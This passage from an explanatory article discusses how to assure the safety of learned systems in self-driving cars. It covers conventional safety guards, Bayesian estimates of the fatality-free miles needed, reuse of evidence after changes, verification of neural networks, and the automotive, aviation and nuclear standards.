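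"Probability of Perfection" suggests adding layers. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard will detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard. A third system between them, with different sensors or a differently trained network, could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. This middle layer only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate, so nobody has to show that it ensures safety. The table shows how the paper rates the main arrangements.

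| Arrangement | Assurance for the whole system |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and driving, no guard | None |
| Conventional guard that uses the same learned picture of the road | None, because the picture may be wrong |
| The same guard, with a picture built by several diverse perception systems | Weak |
| Conventional guard with its own simple sensors | Strong within its scope, but interventions may be crude |
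| The last two combined | Strong within the same scope, with fewer crude interventions |

Diverse perception is rated only "weak" because the systems, like any two diverse channels, may fail on the same difficult scene. In San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the pedestrian for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of test scenes would have included this.

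Another proposal is to build several guards, each for one narrow set of conditions called a micro-ODD (an ODD, or "operational design domain", is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work). One guard might use radar and emergency braking in city traffic, while another looks further ahead on highways and reduces speed earlier. A selector has to recognise the current conditions and choose the guard. It probably needs machine learning too, although its task is much simpler than recognising everything on the road. The safety claim has to account fully for the selector's mistakes, because a guard's probability of perfection means little outside the conditions it was built for.

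Some learned systems produce outputs that conventional software can check directly. A proof checker, for example, lets assessors use an AI model's proofs without trusting the model. This approach also works for designs, schedules and code, but not for perception in a self-driving car, because the car has no independent record of what is on the road.

### How many miles without a fatality

An assessor has to combine evidence from road testing with some prior belief, and Zhao and colleagues did this with conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor is 90% confident, before the road tests, that a car has at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile, a hundredth of the rate for American drivers in 2013. The assessor is also certain that the rate is not below 10⁻¹⁵, since a tyre may fail on a highway even if the software is perfect. The prior therefore puts no probability on a rate of exactly zero.

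The goal is 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. After *n* miles without a fatality, the worst case is that the car's rate is either exactly at the engineering goal, ε, or just above the human rate, *p*. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, the miles needed are approximately

*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (*p* − ε)

where 19 is 0.95/0.05. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the other rows apply the same formula.

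| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A well-known RAND Corporation study, which used classical statistics and no prior, arrived at 275 million miles. A strong prior thus cuts the required driving by three-quarters, but the last row shows how much of the conclusion comes from the prior. A thousand cars driving 200 miles a day could cover 69 million miles in a year, but justifying the 90% is harder.

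Zhao and colleagues use perfection only indirectly, suggesting that the 90% confidence could come from safety subsystems without machine learning, which conventional verification might show to be perfect or nearly so. If the assessor instead had 90% confidence that the whole car was perfect, the formula would give 68.6 million miles rather than 69.2 million, so exact perfection adds almost nothing to this claim.

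A probability of perfection would matter over a longer period. A fleet of a million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would average about one fatality a year if it just met the engineering goal, and no amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim stricter than that goal. A 90% probability of perfection would give at least a 90% chance of no fatalities due to the software, however far the fleet drove.

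Bishop and colleagues don't expect substantial confidence in perfection for cars that millions of consumers will drive anywhere, so they use a very low failure rate instead. In their example, a decision maker has 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. That is nearly as good as perfection for the first million kilometres, the distance ten cars would cover in ten months if each drove 10,000 kilometres a month.

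A single fatality greatly increases the miles required. For a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile, the formula gives 186 million miles if there are no fatalities, and Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.9 billion if there is one. After a fatality, the worst case puts a good car's rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. A fatality is almost impossible at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car isn't good. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to 2.2 billion miles. If the floor were zero, no number of miles would be enough to support the claim.

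Salako and Muhammad found a subtler version of this problem in a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. An assessor who sets a floor only for the total error rate leaves open the possibility that a good monitor never brakes needlessly. If the monitor then brakes needlessly even once, worst-case confidence drops to zero permanently. Setting a separate floor for each kind of error avoids this.

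### When the car or the road changes

Developers often update their cars or move them to new places. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, and the assessor is 99% confident that it will be no less safe in another. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs about 19 million more miles in the second city. With only 80% confidence, it needs around 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because the 90% prior belief applied directly only to the first city.

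The same calculation covers a new software version, a case that *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) studies further. In the example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions replace only about 120 under the new ones.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to using one accident rate for all roads. In one invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident, but more of those miles than expected are in the most dangerous of five conditions. The estimated share of driving in that condition rises from 10% to 23%. The expected accident rate within each condition falls, but the overall rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 per thousand miles. In a model with a single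 rate, the same miles would only lower the expected rate.

Popov concludes that single-rate predictions, including conservative ones, can be too optimistic. The numbers are artificial, but the criticism is sound, because the conservative predictions are conservative about the prior but not about the mix of roads. A perfect guard would not have this problem within its specified conditions.

### Assurance of the learned component itself

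Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective reasonably reply that if a car's guard needs learned perception to cover most dangers, somebody has to find out how good that perception is. Several groups propose adapting the traditional process by listing hazards, writing requirements for the perception system and assembling training data that cover them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice but not yet an adequate basis for strong assurance.

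Engineers can mathematically prove properties of small neural networks with few inputs. The usual argument from proof applies to these networks, with the usual doubts about the specification and the tools, so machine learning doesn't by itself rule out a probability of perfection. But the methods haven't scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and nobody has a formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

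Much of this work deals with robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change its classification. If a network isn't robust, attackers can make it misread a traffic sign by adding small stickers. But a robust network can still be wrong. For example, it might mistake a pedestrian for a post in every slightly altered version of an image.

A more ambitious proposal is "guaranteed safe AI", which the British research agency ARIA supports through its Safeguarded AI programme. It has three parts: a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI system's behaviour against both. Its proponents aim for quantitative guarantees. Such a guarantee would resemble a claim of perfection, but only if the specification and the world model are right.

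Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. They also compare the proposal with eight steps in the traditional engineering of critical systems and find that it covers three: describing the environment, stating the safety requirements and verifying the system. It omits hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall assurance case, or at best leaves them implicit. This gap is serious, because failures in hazard analysis and requirements made the 737 MAX dangerous, but proponents could fill it without abandoning the idea.

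The verifier has become much more practical since then. The AI-written proofs of 2026 show that proof can now cover far more conventional code than people could have managed, so guards should be easier to verify. They don't show that a learned perception system represents the road correctly, and no guaranteed-safe system for driving on public roads seems to have appeared. A verifier that checks each proposed action while the car is running is a guard too, and depends on perception in the same way.

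Developers of general-purpose language models can't list all the hazards because they don't know all the ways people will use the models. Bloomfield and Rushby expect fine-tuning to leave huge numbers of individually rare defects. The models have become far more capable since the paper was written, but an assessor can't infer from this which defects remain.

### What standards and regulators ask for

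No aviation, automotive or nuclear regulator seems to have accepted a claim resembling perfection for a learned component. The car industry has the most detailed standards, which Salako and Muhammad summarised in August 2026:

- ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including software, and requires more rigorous development where the risk is greater.
- ISO 21448 deals with systems that are dangerous even though nothing has malfunctioned, such as a detector that can't see well in glare.
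- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both of these to components that use AI.
- UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the safety evidence for autonomous products.

ISO 21448 sets out how to argue that a system avoids "unreasonable risk", which is a weaker claim than that it has no dangerous faults. The detector that fails in glare would be imperfect under the theory of perfection, because its design lets it violate a safety property, but its manufacturer could still argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

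UL 4600 also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when part of the safety argument is wrong. For example, if the argument assumes that cars stay at least a metre from pedestrians, the manufacturer should count how often they come closer. These measurements can expose a mistaken assumption before anyone is hurt, which is useful when nobody can examine the system fully in advance.

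The industry guideline F3269-17 endorses conventional guards for unmanned aircraft with complex or learned functions. This approach takes the dependability perspective, and any claim of perfection would apply to the guard. A large neural network in an airliner can't follow the current DO-178C route, because reviewers can't relate its weights to requirements.

Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two kinds of evidence about software: proof of "production excellence" from the developers, and independent checks, including statistical testing (Bishop and colleagues, 2022). The evidence of production excellence would be weak for a learned component, so its safety case would have to rely mostly on tests, which can support a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ at best. A plant that needed a lower probability would still have to use a conventional shutdown system as a backup.
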